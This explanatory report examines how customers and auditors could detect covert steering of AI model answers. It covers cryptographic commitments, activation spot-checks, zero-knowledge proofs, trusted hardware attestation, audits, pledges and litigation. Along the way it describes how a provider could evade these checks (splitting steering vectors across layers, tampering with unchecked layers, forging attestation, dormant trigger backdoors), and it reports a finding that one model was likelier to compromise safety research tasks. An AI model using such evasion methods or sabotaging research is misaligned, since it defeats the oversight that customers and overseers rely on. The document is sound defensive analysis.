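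The provider could also commit the unsteered logits, but then the answer has to follow from them and the seed. In the published algorithm the server picks the seed, so it could search for one that makes the unmodified model recommend the Birch, and the proof would still be valid. To prevent this, the customer would have to choose the seed, as with Token-DiFR. The provider could still invent logits that stay within the limit, and at a distance of 0.1 it could raise the chance of recommending the Birch from 50% to 60%.

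Auditors also need many accounts that the provider can't link to each other, because once an auditor reveals an account, the provider could treat that account honestly. But every answer comes with a commitment, so a customer who suspects targeting could ask for a proof of a particular answer they received.

### Checking random steps of the computation

Each activation is computed from earlier activations and the weights, so an auditor can also open one activation together with its inputs and recompute it. Suppose the inputs are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and their weights are 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0. The result should be 1.0 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 1.0. If the provider's code had added 0.8, the committed result would be 1.8, and the auditor would notice.

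*TensorCommitments* applies this idea to the residual stream at every layer. It replaces the hashes in the Merkle tree with polynomials, which makes the openings much shorter. After the provider publishes the root, the auditor chooses some layers and recomputes selected numbers, which requires the weights but no GPU. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, preparing the evidence took 98.6 milliseconds after an inference run of about 10 seconds, and checking it took 12 milliseconds.

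Its threat model includes tampering with activations, so it covers steering in principle. Its experiments tested random noise, altered prompts and cheaper versions of the model, but not steering vectors. It detected 96.02% of attacks in the main comparison, while TOPLOC, which examines only the last layer, detected 82.59%. The gap was larger for 4-bit copies, with detection rates of 90% and 62%.

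An ordinary steering vector changes nearly every number in the layer where the code adds it. A few checks in that layer should expose it if the changes exceed the tolerance for numerical noise. A provider could respond by splitting the vector into small pieces and adding them at many layers.

The auditor also has to check the right layer. *TensorCommitments* includes a method for finding the most influential layers, but a provider that knows the auditor always checks those can tamper with the others. In a test against such a provider, every attack went undetected, although only 3.98% changed the output. When the auditor chose layers at random, about 20% of attacks went undetected, and 10.62% both went undetected and changed the output. Since a steering vector is designed to change the output, using one would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest. The paper recommends combining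 the two selection methods, so that tampering with any layer risks detection.

Anchuri and colleagues check a chain of steps instead. The auditor picks one of the model's output numbers at random and recomputes it from its inputs, then picks one of those inputs and repeats until it reaches the prompt. The recomputation uses the true weights, which are fixed by a commitment that the developer publishes after training. Checking isolated numbers was less effective because the differences between models appeared mostly in late layers, so a random check in an early layer would probably pass even with a different model.

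In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the path test distinguished the specified model from every substitute. The researchers also swapped a model's most and least likely tokens and then adjusted the intermediate activations to fit the false output, but every attempt left a measurable inconsistency. The test takes milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof takes minutes.

These results don't extend to every kind of cheating, and Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem. If a provider changed one number in a layer of 4,096, checking a single path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the change, and checking 1,000 paths would have at most about a 22% chance. Ordinary steering is easier to find because it changes many numbers. The openings also reveal some of the model's weights and activations, so the method suits open-weight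 models better than secret ones. With an open-weight model, an auditor with enough hardware can instead replay the whole answer, as in VeriLLM.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a way to settle a dispute between two hosts when at least one is honest. The customer compares the hosts' commitments halfway through the computation. If the commitments match, the dispute is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The customer keeps halving the disputed part until only one step remains, then recomputes that step. A computation with a million steps would take about 20 comparisons. The hosts would need to use identical arithmetic, or small numerical differences would create disputes between honest hosts.

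None of these step-by-step checks shows by itself that the provider used the committed computation to write the answer. *TensorCommitments* states that its commitment checks do not establish where the values came from. A provider could still write a steered answer, run the honest model over it, and commit to that run. To prevent this, the auditor also has to check how the provider chose each token, and the seed used for those choices must not come from the provider.

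### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show, without revealing its weights, that the weights it committed to turn a given prompt into a given output. The provider's software writes every step of the model's computation as a set of equations, then produces a short proof that all of them hold. An auditor can check this proof much faster than it could re-run the model. If the equations describe the unsteered model, they will not all hold when the provider adds even a very weak steering vector.

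The proofs are hard to use with ordinary services because their equations need exact arithmetic, while GPUs round their results in ways that vary between runs. Guo and colleagues note that zkLLM, a proof system for language models, and the later zkGPT therefore work only with integer versions of a model, which run inefficiently on GPUs. A provider would have to serve the integer version or prove something slightly different from what it served.

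Proofs also take a long time to produce. According to *TensorCommitments*, zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove an inference with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the auditor takes nearly 4 seconds to check the proof. Anchuri and colleagues give a figure of about 15 minutes and say that such proofs typically take at least 1,000 times as long as the computation.

No provider could prove every answer this way, but one might be able to prove a sample. At 803 seconds each, the 3,000 daily audits in Guo and colleagues' example would need 28 machines running around the clock. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 2,100. The provider would also have to commit to its answers before learning which ones to prove.

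A proof covers only what its statement specifies. If the statement leaves out part of the prompt, the provider can insert a hidden sentence favouring the Birch and still prove that the model processed the prompt correctly. The statement must also specify a seed that the provider didn't choose.

### What did the provider commit to?

All of these methods can show that the provider ran the function it committed to, but not that the function is free of steering. Anchuri and colleagues point out that any such scheme requires both sides to agree first on which function the provider should compute.

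If a developer built a steering vector into its secret weights before publishing their hash, it could produce a valid proof for every biased answer. The committed program could also contain a detector and a rule for steering answers about vacuum cleaners, and the proof would then confirm that the provider had applied the rule correctly.

Such a proof would still limit what the developer could do. If all customers check their answers against the same commitment, the developer can't secretly run a different function for one of them. The statement could also specify that the function's only inputs are the prompt, the seed and the committed weights. The function then couldn't use a customer's name or account unless that information appeared in the prompt. The developer could still slant answers by topic, but an auditor with any account could find the slant by asking the right questions.

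The date of the commitment matters too. Suppose the developer commits to its weights and program in January, and the maker of the Birch first offers it money in June. If a July answer comes with a proof tied to the January commitment, the developer can't have changed the weights or program used for that answer in return for the money. It might still have built in a bias before January, or a dormant switch, such as a code word that makes the model favour whichever brand follows it. To use the switch, the developer would have to add the code word to the prompt, which a customer could detect if the proof covered the whole prompt. Each new model needs a new commitment, so a model released in July could contain a bias that the developer added in June.

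If the weights and the program match a public release, anyone can calculate the same hashes and study the model for bias. A proof can then rule out hidden changes by the host, even those planned years in advance.

| What the provider committed to | What a valid proof rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weights and program | A different function for this answer | Steering inside the committed function |
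| The same, committed before a motive arose | Steering added because of that motive | Older biases and dormant switches |
| Publicly released weights and program | Hidden changes by the host | Biases in the release, which anyone can look for |

A developer of a secret model could also prove how it produced the weights. Liu cites a system that gives zero-knowledge proofs that a model came from a declared training process, at 16.8 seconds per training step. These proofs could expose a steering vector that the developer added to the weights after training, but not a preference for the Birch that the model learned from the declared training data.

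## Can trusted hardware show that nothing was added?

Some processors can sign a statement of which software a server has loaded, and a customer can check that statement before sending a prompt. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. It rules out steering only if the statement covers everything that can influence the answer, and if the provider, which controls the machine, hasn't compromised the hardware.

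The protected part of the machine is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the processor isolates from everything else on the computer. Older designs protected a small region of memory. Newer ones, as *Privacy-Preserving LLMs in Practice* explains, encrypt the memory of an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Their security doesn't depend on trusting the host's software for managing virtual machines. Intel sells this technology as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The provider can still switch the virtual machine off, but it shouldn't be able to read or alter what is inside.

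### From the processor to the customer

Remote attestation is how the customer learns what is running in the TEE. The processor measures the first software that starts, and each program then measures the next item before loading it. For example, suppose the serving code, its configuration and the weights have the digests 20, 9 and 33, and we use the toy hash from the previous section, where H(a, b) is the remainder when 3a + 7b is divided by 101.

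1. **Measure.** The machine starts from 0 and combines each digest with the running result: H(0, 20) = 39, H(39, 9) = 79 and H(79, 33) = 64. The measurement is 64.
2. **Sign.** The processor signs the measurement with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The signed statement also includes a random number from the customer, so the provider can't reuse an old statement, and the protected machine's public key.
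3. **Compare.** The customer's software checks the signature and compares 64 with the published value for the approved release.
4. **Send.** If the values match, the customer's software encrypts the prompt with the public key, so that only the protected machine can read it.

If the provider edits the configuration to switch on a steering plug-in, and the configuration's digest changes from 9 to 10, the measurement becomes 85 and the customer's software refuses to send the prompt. Parallel serving, where the provider sends one customer to a different machine, also fails. Each customer checks their own connection, so that machine would have to pass the check too.

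Liu suggests combining attestation with commitments, because a commitment alone doesn't prove where the committed record came from. In an attested machine, the approved software generates the answer and can sign it, so the provider can't substitute an answer from elsewhere.

Most of a language model's computation happens on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential-computing mode and sign their own statements about their firmware and settings. Software in the protected virtual machine checks the GPU's statement before sending it the weights, and encrypts data between the virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU's statement doesn't cover the model it runs, so evidence about the weights and the serving code has to come from the virtual machine.

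### What it costs

The encryption slows the service, but Cai and colleagues expect less overhead than with zero-knowledge proofs. They see a larger obstacle in TEEs' dependence on particular hardware, which the provider has to adopt.

AFTUNE, a system from March 2026, uses a TEE only for checking. According to Liu, it records traces of the computation during fine-tuning and inference, and spot-checks them by recomputing parts inside a TEE. AFTUNE adds 14% to 83% to the running time.

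Like the random layer checks described earlier, a spot-check can only catch a change in a step it covers. Suppose the provider steers at one of 80 layers, and each check recomputes four random layers. The check has a 5% chance of including the steered layer in any one answer, and about a 95% chance of including it at least once over 60 answers.

### What the measurement has to cover

A provider can bias an answer through any part of the system that the measurement leaves out.

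| Part of the system | How it could favour the Birch | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving code and plug-ins | Add a vector to the activations | Measure them before they start |
| Configuration and start-up scripts | Switch on a plug-in or insert a hidden prompt | Measure every file |
| Weights | Contain the vector as a bias | Hash the file and compare it with the developer's release |
| Vectors, adapters and cache entries that arrive later | Change the computation after start-up | Make the measured code reject them, or measure them as they load |

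Additions loaded after start-up are the easiest to miss. If the approved code fetches a steering vector from the provider's database an hour later, the measurement in the toy example is still 64. Some serving software accepts such additions by design. For instance, vLLM-Lens can take a steering vector as part of a request, and vLLM can move its KV cache to a file system. An auditor who finds either feature in an approved release has to check how the release limits it.

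Start-up scripts matter because they run before the model does. In June 2026 Phala, a company that rents out confidential virtual machines, reported that an attacker had replaced the scripts on other customers' machines. Saving the change restarted each machine, and the new script copied that machine's secrets to the attacker's server. Phala said the attack did not affect its attestation chain. A script in the same position could also have installed a steering plug-in. If the measurement includes the script, a customer can detect the change only by checking again after the restart.

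The customer also has to compare the weights with the right release. Phala sells access to an "uncensored" version of Google's Gemma 4 26B in an attested environment. According to its listing on Phala's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) page, the alteration reduced refusals from 100 out of 100 requests to 11. Phala discloses the change, so it isn't an integrity attack. But attestation works just as well for the altered model as for Google's, and a customer could tell which one is running only from the hash of the weights.

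### Who has read the software?

A customer who sees the expected measurement still needs to know what that software does, because a provider could publish the measurement of a release that contains a steering vector. Someone independent must be able to read the source code and rebuild the program from it. In a reproducible build, the same source always produces the same bytes, so anyone can compile it and check that the result matches the published measurement. Without this check, the provider could publish clean source code and run a program compiled from different code.

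A public log of releases makes it harder to give one customer a special version. If customers' software accepts only measurements in the log, and the provider can't delete or change entries, a release that favours the Birch for a single person has to appear there publicly. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, adds that logs let an auditor check later what ran on a given day. That would help a customer who comes to doubt an old answer.

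Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for Apple's devices, uses such a log. Apple publishes the software for every production release, and its devices send requests only to servers whose attested software is in the log. Researchers can run the releases on a Mac with demonstration models, so they can look for code that leaks data but not for a bias in the weights that Apple serves.

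Publishing software doesn't guarantee that anyone examines it thoroughly. Both Phala and its competitor NEAR AI build on dstack, an open-source system for running software in TEEs. Miller says a 2025 audit of dstack by the security firm zkSecurity is the only professional audit of the software behind these services. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* covered components such as the service that handles attestation requests and a tool for disk encryption, and Phala fixed the problems the audit found. Volunteers do most of the other checking.

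### Private answers can still be biased

Companies mostly sell confidential inference as a way to protect data. When Phala brought its service to OpenRouter in April 2025, its *Secure, Privacy & Verifiable LLMs with GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter!* (2025) stressed the need to protect users' inputs and the model itself, as valuable intellectual property. To rule out steering, however, a customer needs outsiders to be able to identify the model's weights and study them, which is possible with the open-weight models that Phala and NEAR AI serve. OpenAI is also testing private inference, according to Miller, but a service can keep every question private and still steer the answers inside the TEE.

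An intermediary can undermine privacy and integrity if part of the request is sent outside the encryption. Venice, a reseller, encrypts the customer's prompt for the protected machine. But the key that the machine uses to encrypt its answer is sent outside that encryption, and Venice's server rewrites this part of every request. A security researcher, KTibow, reported that an insider at Venice could substitute their own key and read the answers. The insider could presumably also rewrite an answer before passing it on, unless the customer checked the machine's signature.

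KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could extract a conversation by inserting the instruction "repeat all previous content" into it. They could presumably insert an instruction to recommend the Birch in the same way. Miller writes that four volunteer reviews of the code since March, including his own, had missed the flaw with the key.

### When approved software has a hole

In November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source serving engine, to run code on one of NEAR AI's protected inference servers without breaking the hardware, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026). The attacker could have watched requests being processed there on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI notes that confidential computing protects data from the machine's operator, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE.

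Miller traces the attack to SGLang's route for updating a model's weights while the model is running. This route can execute data it receives as code, so it needs an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never configured one. The only remaining barrier was NEAR AI's proxy, the program that decrypts requests and passes them to the model. A bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through.

The start-up measurement would presumably have matched throughout, because NEAR AI had approved both the engine and its configuration. The incident report describes access to data, not altered answers, but someone who can run code next to the model can also attach a steering hook. The update route would be a concern even without the bug, because it is meant to change the weights after start-up.

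Because NEAR AI publishes its code and configuration, an outside company nearly found the problem in time. The company, teemoon, makes an Android app for NEAR AI and had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's releases. In August it noted that the control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. It missed the bug in the proxy and didn't notice that one of the routes could run code.

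### Was Phala's compromised server attested?

Phala disclosed a more serious failure the same month, after the security company Dragos used planted secrets to show that outsiders were reading prompts sent to AI hosts. Enter.co reports that, by Phala's account, an attacker compromised a server handling OpenRouter customers' requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. The compromise lasted from 21 to 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. The attacker also took application credentials from the affected virtual machines.

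Phala advertises this model as running in a GPU TEE, with attestation and signed receipts. But Miller, who links to Phala's detailed report, says the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also needed to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. He adds that Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software in bypass mode.

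The label on the model's page therefore didn't mean that the TEE was protecting every request. A customer could have noticed the bypass only if it showed up in the attestation evidence and they checked that evidence for the server that handled their request. Phala tells customers on its page to use a verified client to authenticate the evidence. Someone who only sent a prompt through OpenRouter would have had to rely on someone else to do that.

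The incident is evidence that the service was badly run, not that Intel's or NVIDIA's hardware was flawed. It involved theft, and Enter.co mentions no altered answers. But the TEE was supposed to keep out the provider as well as intruders. If Phala's staff could put a production server into bypass mode without customers noticing, they could also have run a steering plug-in on it.

### The provider owns the machine

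Most users of a TEE worry about outside attackers or a careless cloud company. A customer worried about an integrity attack has to assume that the attacker configures the server, chooses when to update it and may be able to open its case.

In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that needs only control of the host's software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains how it works. When the server starts, its firmware is supposed to lock the settings that direct traffic to memory. Malicious firmware skips this step and diverts the security processor's writes. As a result, the table that controls access to protected memory is never set up, but the processor still reports success.

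The host can then read and write the protected memory, so it could insert a steering vector directly. The researchers also forged attestation reports, which made a malicious system pass as an approved one. The attack worked every time on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. They reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, eight months before it became public. AMD has issued firmware updates, and customers can protect themselves by rejecting attestations from machines with old firmware.

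Intel disclosed flaws in TDX and its microcode in August 2026. Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) says they posed no threat to BuilderNet, a blockchain system that uses TDX, because it has no untrusted users with privileged access. That reason doesn't apply to customers of a hosted model, because the provider has privileged access. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* describes a timing attack whose main requirement is also a fully privileged host. The attack measures the delays between memory faults to extract secrets from vulnerable code. A provider that used it to extract the protected machine's private key could impersonate that machine.

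Physical attacks are harder to fix with an update. In 2025 the Battering RAM attack placed a device costing about $50 between the processor and its memory, then redirected memory accesses after start-up. It defeated protections on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, a similar attack on newer DDR5 memory published that October, recorded encrypted memory traffic and recovered attestation keys from it. With such a key, a provider could sign a statement that any computer was running the approved software, even one that was steering every answer towards the Birch.

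Both attacks require physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD don't promise to prevent such attacks. A provider with its own data centre has that access, but one that rents machines from a cloud company would need the company's help. Customers therefore have somewhat more reason to trust attestation when the provider rents its machines.

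## What can protect a customer when the weights are secret?

A developer that keeps its weights secret usually writes the specification, holds the only copy of the model and runs the servers. The customer has no reference run to compare answers with, and a proof or signed measurement shows only that the developer ran software it chose itself. To rule out steering, the customer needs someone who can look inside the company, or an enforceable promise. A few very large customers can also get a copy of the model and have someone other than the developer run it.

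### Taking the model off the developer's servers

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude in this way. In March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A contract dispute in 2026 led a court to examine how much control Anthropic kept over the models.

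The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March the department designated the company a supply chain risk. One of the laws it used reserves that label for the danger that an adversary may sabotage a national security system or maliciously add an unwanted function. The department argued in a filing, quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, that Anthropic could disable Claude or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations.

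Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing this to a model already in use. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) summarizes the company's evidence, much of it from its head of public sector. According to that evidence, once Anthropic gives the model to the department or a main contractor, it can't open, alter or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor can't change an answer.

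The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene while it is answering. In 2025, that version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

At a hearing on 24 March, reported by S&P Global, Judge Rita Lin asked why a company that questioned how the department worked should be suspected of planning to "build in a kill switch". The government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter a model once it was deployed. He also conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude on government systems without consent, though he said an audit was under way.

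The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, had declared it reasonably likely that the company would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his declaration of 24 March, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government later told the court that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence about access. That evidence is stronger than an ordinary company assurance because the government could examine its own systems and had a strong reason to contradict Anthropic if it found a way for the company to access them.

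A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on 25 September in a parallel case under a different procurement law, ruling 2–1 that the department could exclude Anthropic. The majority, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), said the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent work the department considered authorized.

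Anthropic later said in its petition that the majority took "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling a system, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, even a restriction that the company openly builds into Claude can count as manipulation. That meaning is much broader than an integrity attack, which has to be undisclosed.

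Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

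### What separation leaves open

If Anthropic can't reach the running model, it can't switch on a steering vector when a particular official asks about a supplier, so any bias has to be in the model when the company delivers it. Whoever holds the delivered weights can also do reference runs and examine the activations.

But the developer can train a bias into the model before delivery. Each update is another opportunity, because Anthropic replaces an old Claude model with a newly trained one instead of patching it. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human responses.

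Tests like these can find a general slant. IAPS considers systematic political bias the least worrying form of tampering with a model, because standard evaluations detect it relatively easily. A narrow trigger is much harder to find. If the model favours the Birch only when a prompt contains one particular contract number, testers who don't know the number could send a million prompts and see nothing wrong.

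Lin acknowledged in her order that many defence suppliers could try to introduce unwanted functions through updates without detection. She rejected the designation partly because this risk was not specific to Anthropic.

Separation also lets the host steer the model. A contractor running Claude Gov could add a vector to the activations, and Anthropic couldn't see it. Separation therefore protects customers only if they run the model themselves or can supervise the company that does. A small business buying Claude through Anthropic's API has no such separation and has to rely on what Anthropic says about its own servers.

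### What would a pledge have to forbid?

Forethought proposes that AI companies pledge not to degrade or alter answers through undisclosed changes that are applied at run time only under certain conditions. It also wants them to extend their model specs, which describe how a model should behave, to everything they deploy. A company could declare that its existing spec also covers any service built around the model, or publish a separate system spec that describes how the whole service operates.

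A system spec could make the pledge easier to check by listing the parts of the service that can change an answer:

| Part of the service | What the system spec could state | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Which models may answer under each name | An unlisted model answers |
| Hidden prompts | Their text, or at least their purpose | The provider adds a sentence favouring the Birch |
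| Classifiers | Which subjects they look for and what happens when they fire | A classifier looks for an unlisted subject |
| Changes to activations | Their purpose and which requests they affect | The provider steers shopping advice |
| Notices | Which changes the customer will see reported with the answer | The provider makes one of these changes silently |

Forethought's version of the pledge leaves two gaps. A provider would break the pledge if it steered only answers about vacuum cleaners, but if it added the same steering vector to every request, it could argue that the change wasn't conditional. It could also train the preference into the weights and make no change at run time. To close these gaps, the pledge would have to cover every undisclosed run-time change, and the model spec would have to rule out favouritism in the model itself.

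A pledge can also be too broad. A provider that uses lower precision when its servers are busy is making a conditional change that alters some answers. Few companies could sign a pledge that counted this as a breach, but the pledge would mean little if each company could decide which changes were too small to mention. Companies could instead publish a tolerance, such as a maximum loss of one percentage point on named tests, and disclose any change that exceeds it. The pledge would also have to require them to disclose any change meant to influence recommendations, however small, because a shift from 50% to 55% in favour of the Birch might not affect a test score.

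The company and its customers could still disagree about what "undisclosed" means. Anthropic described Fable 5's hidden limit in its system card, so a promise to disclose such changes somewhere would not have prevented it. Forethought therefore adds that disclosures should be prominent. To let customers know which of their answers were worse, the provider would also have to promise to include a notice with each affected answer.

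### Who would notice a breach?

Customers usually couldn't tell if a provider broke a pledge not to make hidden run-time changes, because they can test only the model's answers. Employees would be more likely to notice, and Forethought argues that they could reasonably blow the whistle, just as they could if the company violated its model spec. It calls the protection from such pledges "rather weak" and expects outside verification to replace them.

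One weakness is that very few employees might know about a change. Making and loading a steering vector is easy enough that an engineer with the right access might be able to do it without telling anyone. If the company requires two people to approve every change to its servers, at least one other person has to know. IAPS recommends access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats. Tamper-proof logs would also give a whistleblower evidence to show an outsider.

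These measures work best against a rogue employee. If senior managers order the change, they may also control who can approve it, who can read the log and what happens to an employee who objects. The employee then needs somewhere outside the company to report the change and legal protection for doing so.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. A paid preference for the Birch would not fall into either category, but an employee who reported it might be able to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects staff who tell the authorities about suspected violations of other laws. If the company has publicly pledged to customers that it doesn't secretly steer answers, the employee has a clearer reason to suspect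 unlawful deception.

### Letting an auditor inside

An auditor can look for tampering before any employee becomes suspicious, but the protection depends on what the company lets the auditor see. The serving software can steer answers without changing the weights, so besides the weights, the auditor needs the serving code, its configuration, the hidden prompts and a record of changes to all of them.

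Even then, the company could show the auditor one set of files and run another. Remote attestation could expose this if the auditor published the digest of the release it inspected. The weights would stay secret, but customers would have to trust both the hardware and the auditor's judgement of the weights.

Outside testers have so far contributed mainly evidence about how models behave, which doesn't show what a company's servers later do to a customer's request. Besides the Department of War's tests, one example is the UK AI Security Institute's work on Mythos 5. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the institute found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this finding in its system card, so outside testing can bring unfavorable results to light.

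Simula also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, some of which depend on Anthropic's internal testing tools or on configurations that the public API doesn't offer. An auditor with inside access could repeat those tests and compare the tested configuration with the one that serves customers.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed itself to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. Evaluators who stay inside a company could be much more useful against hidden steering than occasional visitors. Forethought points out that a company can introduce or withdraw conditional changes quickly. Suppose a provider steers answers on three days in every 30, and an auditor inspects the live servers on four random days a year. Each visit has a 10% chance of falling on a day with steering, so the chance that at least one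 does is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

If the provider knows the dates of an auditor's visits in advance, it can reduce the chance of detection to zero. A complete, tamper-proof log would let the auditor find all the earlier changes in a single visit. Embedded evaluators would therefore need to read the serving logs as well as test new models. They would also need to be free to report a breach without the company's permission.

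Panin (2026), in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control*, cites a report by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors that puts the cost of a baseline audit at $300,000 to $600,000, and of the next level at more than $1 million. A leading AI company can afford that, but most customers can't. If the company pays, however, it may also choose the auditor and decide whether to renew the contract.

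### Can customers sue?

Customers can sue a company for misleading them, and courts have begun to apply ordinary consumer law to AI subscriptions. In *Kahn v. Anthropic*, two subscribers object to an advertisement for plans with "5x or 20x more usage" than the cheaper Pro plan. The plans offer that much in each five-hour session, but weekly limits also apply. The subscribers calculate that, for one model, the plans give only 3.5 and 6 times as much usage per week as Pro.

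On 6 November 2026, the court let part of the case proceed. Justia's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* explains that the test under California's consumer law is whether a significant portion of reasonable consumers could be misled. The judge found the advertisement plausibly misleading but did not find that Anthropic broke the law. He also held that one plaintiff had not given enough detail to show personal rather than commercial use of Claude, which one of the statutes requires. A business that received steered advice might therefore have to rely on a different statute or its contract.

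Panin, who runs an AI computing company, reports that Anthropic is defending a consolidated class action, *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation*. The plaintiffs allege that the company wrongfully degraded paid Claude plans between 4 March and 6 May 2026. *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (Varona, 2026) describes a proposed class action in July whose plaintiffs also blamed Anthropic's "backend decisions" for a decline in quality. These are allegations, and a decline in quality can have causes other than a deliberate attack.

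Subscribers who complain about degraded service may get an explanation from the provider. In April, Anthropic published an account of what had gone wrong with its coding tool, Claude Code, including a lower default setting for how much the model reasons. Someone covertly steered towards the Birch would probably get no such explanation and might never suspect anything.

If a customer did find enough evidence to start a case, the court could order the provider to hand over internal records, which no test of the answers can obtain. The customer would also need to show that the provider had said something misleading or broken a contract. A pledge or system spec would make this easier, because the customer could compare the records with a specific promise.

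A law against deception doesn't necessarily require a provider to announce every change. California's frontier AI act comes closer, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified one, including any general restrictions on its use. But the act focuses on catastrophic risk and doesn't expressly require notice when a provider adds a steering vector or a hidden prompt. A customer who wants advance notice of such changes would be safer asking for it in the contract, as Panin recommends, although a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get it.

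### How much may a provider keep secret?

Providers have good reason to keep some details of their safeguards secret. As Anthropic argued in defence of the hidden limit on Fable 5, safeguards become easier to get around as people learn more about them.

Disclosure can also hurt a developer commercially. The appeals court's majority supported its ruling against Anthropic by citing the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to say less about its restrictions.

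A provider can keep a detector's workings secret and still disclose what happens when it fires. It could tell the public which subjects it restricts and what happens to the answers, and show an auditor the exact rules, the number of affected requests and the rate of false positives. If attaching a notice to each affected answer would be too dangerous, the auditor's checks would matter more, because innocent customers would have no other way to learn that the safeguard had affected them. A provider that favours the Birch for money can't justify secrecy on these grounds, since telling customers about the payment wouldn't help anyone get around a safeguard.
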